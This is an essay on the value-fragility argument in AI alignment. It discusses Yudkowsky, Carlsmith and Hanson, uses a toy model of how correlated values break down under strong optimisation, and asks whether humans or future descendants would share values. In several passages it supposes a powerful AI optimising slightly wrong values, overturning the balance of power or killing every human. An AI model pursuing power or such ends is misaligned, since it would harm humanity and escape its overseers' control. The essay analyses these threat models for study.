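If people's values would still differ a little after long reflection, that difference could matter a lot. According to the value fragility claim, strongly optimising for slightly wrong values loses almost everything of worth. Yudkowsky's examples, which Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, each leave out one thing that humans value. A powerful AI with no concept of boredom might have us relive one perfect experience for ever. One that lacked our wish for contact with reality might put everyone in machines that produce pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky claimed that more than one of these losses would each be enough to ruin the future, but not that every such loss would.

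Grace replied that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways of being slightly wrong. How much an error matters also depends on how the things we value combine. Suppose a good future has ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1, and an AI provides nine perfectly but omits the tenth. The future is worth 9 out of a possible 10 if we add the scores, and nothing if we multiply them. Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive for ingredients that seem to multiply, such as consciousness, since it is hard to see what would be good about a wonderful life that nobody experienced. They are less persuasive for a sense of humour.

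Carlsmith finds a more general argument in a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once people optimise for it. Exam marks, for example, become a worse measure of what pupils understand once teachers start drilling them for the exam. Two sets of values may agree about all the options people ordinarily face but disagree about the strange options that a very powerful optimiser could reach. Knowing that a future is the best possible by slightly wrong values might then give you no information about its real worth, so you would expect it to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, because someone would have to explain when and why the agreement breaks down.

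How much you lose when someone else chooses the future depends on how closely your values correlate with theirs. Suppose you and a powerful stranger each score every possible future. Both sets of scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. The stranger looks at a million futures and picks his favourite, which on average scores about 4.86 on his scale and 0.9 × 4.86, or 4.38, on yours. Your own favourite would have averaged 4.86 on your scale, so you lose about a tenth of what you could have had. If the correlation is only 0.3, his choice averages 1.46 on your scale, and about 6 per cent of the time it is worse for you than an average future.

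| Correlation between your values and the chooser's | Best of a thousand futures | Best of a million | Best of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (you choose) | 3.24 | 4.86 | 7.11 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 4.38 | 6.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 1.46 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this case, how well you do is proportional to the correlation between your values and those of whoever is in charge. If other humans' values correlate with yours at 0.9 and an AI's at 0.3, you do three times as well under a human. A more powerful search also gives you a better result, as long as the correlation is above zero. If real values behave like this, the weak premise gives you a good reason to prefer a human in charge, and slightly wrong values do little harm.

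Now suppose that the correlation of 0.9 holds only among futures that the stranger scores at 4 or below, and that above 4 your scores are unrelated to his. He scores only about three futures in 100,000 above 4, so the overall correlation is still 0.90 to two decimal places. If he searches a thousand futures, he will probably find none above 4, and his choice is worth 2.80 to you on average. If he searches a million, his favourite will almost certainly score above 4, and it is worth 0 to you on average. The same would be true of a mind whose scores had a correlation of only 0.3 with yours up to 4 and none above it, so the stranger's greater similarity to you would not have helped.

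Value fragility requires something like this breakdown at the extremes. We can't tell from everyday life whether it happens, because people with similar values who get on well are choosing among ordinary options, where their choices would look the same either way.

### What exempts humans?

Carlsmith asks why the argument for fragility, if it is sound, doesn't apply to humans. Some of his friends would accept an eternity of the best experience on repeat, or life in a machine that produced illusions. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends' values would ruin the future if they kept them on reflection and had the power to act on them. Carlsmith asks whether most humans are "paperclippers" relative to one another.

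Two kinds of utilitarian show how similar people can want very different things. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering. Besides being human, many people in both groups think in the same style and belong to the same blogging communities. Yet with unlimited power, a classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while a negative utilitarian would empty it to prevent suffering. Classical utilitarians might also split into factions over slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure.

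Carlsmith borrows an explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area. The lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so any of the trains will do for a trip between those stations. After West Oakland, one line goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Utilitarianism and religious morality agree about theft and charity because people developed both from the same familiar cases, but they may agree about little else.

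Carlsmith also applies Soares's and Yudkowsky's explanations of why AIs will go wrong to humans. Soares expects the first AI minds to be tangles of motives, and their final goals to depend on the details of how each mind sorts out its tangle. Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects our beliefs but not our goals. An engineer who gets her sums wrong may see her bridge fall down, but nothing similar happens to her if she wants the wrong things. Human minds are tangled too, and reality corrects our goals no more than it corrects an AI's. Carlsmith grants that people start out closer to one another than to an AI, and asks how much closer they would need to be to end up with shared values.

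The weak premise can't settle whether humans share values, because it is only the claim that human differences are relatively small, whereas the fragility argument depends on whether they are small enough in absolute terms. A ratio of 0.14 would not show that humans share values if a difference of a tenth of the human range were already too large. Bostrom acknowledged in his footnote about brains that a difference that looks small can have profound effects.

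Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning would lead you to trust only your present self, since you might read a book and want something slightly different tomorrow. Carlsmith is clear that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this. But anyone who accepts that value is fragile and that one agent will optimise the future very hard needs a further reason to avoid that conclusion.

### Agreement, bargains and tolerance

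One possible reason to think humans share values is that they would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Almost all societies that once practised slavery now condemn it, which is some evidence for convergence. But the defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved, which more knowledge could correct. It is less obvious what fact would settle a dispute between someone who wants to live in the illusion machine and someone who thinks that would waste a life.

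The weak premise makes it likelier that people's reflections would start from similar places, but that doesn't guarantee convergence either. We would also need to know whether reflection tends to shrink small differences between people or widen them.

Another reply is that people with different values can make a deal. Much of what people want concerns their own lives, so in a large universe the man who wants the illusion machine could have it while his neighbour stayed outside. A deal works best if people's wants are limited. If half the universe would give each of two people 95 per cent of what they want, both should prefer sharing to tossing a coin for all of it, which gives each 50 per cent on average. Someone who wants as much bliss as possible gains nothing by sharing instead of tossing the coin, because half the universe is worth as much to him as an even chance of the whole. Carlsmith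 adds that if limited wants would solve the problem for humans, we could ask whether engineers might give an AI limited wants too.

People may also agree on a procedure when they disagree about everything else. Yudkowsky (2004) imagined al-Qaeda programmers who want to build an AI and are afraid of making a mistake. They consider what advice they would give an atheist American in the same position. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, because he wouldn't. They could tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to have the AI extrapolate the wishes of the whole world. They would then have to follow the same advice. Each side could accept this in the hope that everyone would eventually adopt its view, though their agreement would presumably be less secure if one side found out that it was going to lose. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether several careful AI projects would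 have anything left to fight over.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith suggests that tolerance can achieve some of what people expect from shared values. You may think that a stamp collector, a noise music fan and a Mormon in your neighbourhood are all wasting their time, but if you are a decent liberal you don't take over their houses. He calls a wish to control what people do in their own space a "meddling preference". Yudkowsky once asked the interviewer Lex Fridman to imagine being a program trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens, whose society he wanted to change. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Fridman, being nice, wouldn't simply slaughter the aliens to escape, although he didn't share their values.

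If many people are like this, a human with great power might leave others alive and free even if his idea of a perfect universe was nothing like theirs. This is the best reply because it doesn't require people to agree about what is good. But not everyone is tolerant, and power may make people less so. Carlsmith doesn't claim that liberal tolerance is a settled ethic or that many kinds of agent would arrive at it.

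He also thinks the threat comes largely from assuming that someone will become dictator of the universe. People have never had identical values. They live together partly because laws, rivals and limited power restrain them, so coexistence involves "a heavy dose of not having to find out" what their neighbours would do with absolute power. A reader of the essay argued similarly that if adding people with different values to the world were bad for you, you should want the Earth to have 800 million people instead of 8 billion. The reader doubted that a smaller population would be better for anyone, or that adding AIs would necessarily make things worse, unless they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

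This comparison is fair as long as nobody can overpower everyone else. Unlike new people, very capable AIs might arrive with enough power to abolish the police. Carlsmith accepts that AI could upset the balance of power, and that a world of many AIs that each want a different kind of office supply would be little better than a world with one such AI.

He thinks a great many humans, even with absolute power, would do far better than a paperclip maximiser, both at not killing everyone and at making a future worth living in. He doesn't offer a measurement, but few people would be indifferent between a future run by a randomly chosen nurse and one made of paperclips. If he is right, slight differences in values don't always ruin the future, which is some evidence that an AI's values might also differ from ours without being worthless.

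Yudkowsky could reply that humans differ from one another too little for their values to break down, while an AI differs from us enough. In the numerical example, suppose that your agreement with a human chooser breaks down at a score of 6 and with an AI at 4. The future chosen from a million is then worth about 4.4 to you if the human chooses and 0 if the AI does. But with a trillion futures to choose from, it is worth 0 either way. Someone who trusts humans with unlimited power has to show that their values never break down in this way, or break down only at scores that no possible search could reach, and neither premise about human likeness is enough to show this.

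### Whether our descendants would be any closer

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people exaggerate the difference between AIs and future humans. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he objects to comparing AIs to an alien invasion because he regards human-level AIs as literally our descendants. He argues that natural selection doesn't favour creatures that fight their descendants for being strange.

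Hanson argues in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that our descendants will soon have values very unlike ours, even without AI. Anthropologists have shown that culture can make people very different from one another. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that rate to increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. People alive today may therefore have to live alongside these descendants. When Hanson asked readers why they worried far more about AIs than about these descendants, most said that humans would still share much more of what we value, but they couldn't explain why.

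Yudkowsky (2004) had accepted part of this. He wrote that something about humanity's distant future is guaranteed to horrify us, and compared us to Americans in 1800, who would have been horrified by much about the year 2000. Even many opponents of slavery would have recoiled from interracial marriage. But he expected the future to shock us because it would be better.

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints an exchange from December 2008 in which Yudkowsky asked what good would survive if almost nobody in the future shared Hanson's values. If the answer was nothing, Yudkowsky said, we should take almost any risk to prevent that future. Hanson replied that he was describing the future he expected, not the one he wanted. His example was copied human minds that were only mildly upset at dying, because other recent copies of them would live on. He could understand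 that attitude, and it didn't seem terrible to him.

Hanson's example is a change that a sympathetic person could understand, so it is a weak test of how much change he would accept. Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars* paraphrases a conversation in which a sceptic called Katja pressed Hanson on this. She suggested that humans have core values, such as happiness, that change little because we are a particular kind of animal, whereas an AI could have any values at all. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Even if so, they presumably preferred a full stomach to an empty one, and we have no comparable reason to expect an arbitrary AI to share such a preference.

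The weak premise gives Katja some support. In the toy case from earlier, people could become three times as varied and still be much closer to one another than to most possible minds. But Hanson compares future humans with the AIs that people will build, which may be much closer to us than most possible minds are. His prediction also covers copied minds, including ones that are later modified, and these needn't keep the biology that Katja relies on. Nobody has measured how far future humans or those AIs would be from us, so we don't know whether future humans will be as alien to us as AIs.

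In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson (2025) takes one of their core arguments to be that a mind's origins are a poor guide to what it will want in new conditions. Our descendants will live in new conditions too, so the same argument applies to them. If it shows that nearly any AI's values would be worthless, its defenders need to explain why it doesn't show the same about our descendants' values.

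The comparison leaves out how the older generation loses its place. Hanson concedes that if AIs are much further from us than future humans are, then future humans are much less likely to kill the generations before them, and he asks readers how sure they are of that. One reader replied that the death of every human seemed an important difference between the two futures, and that Hanson had hardly mentioned it. Children have often adopted values their parents disliked, but most have not killed their parents.
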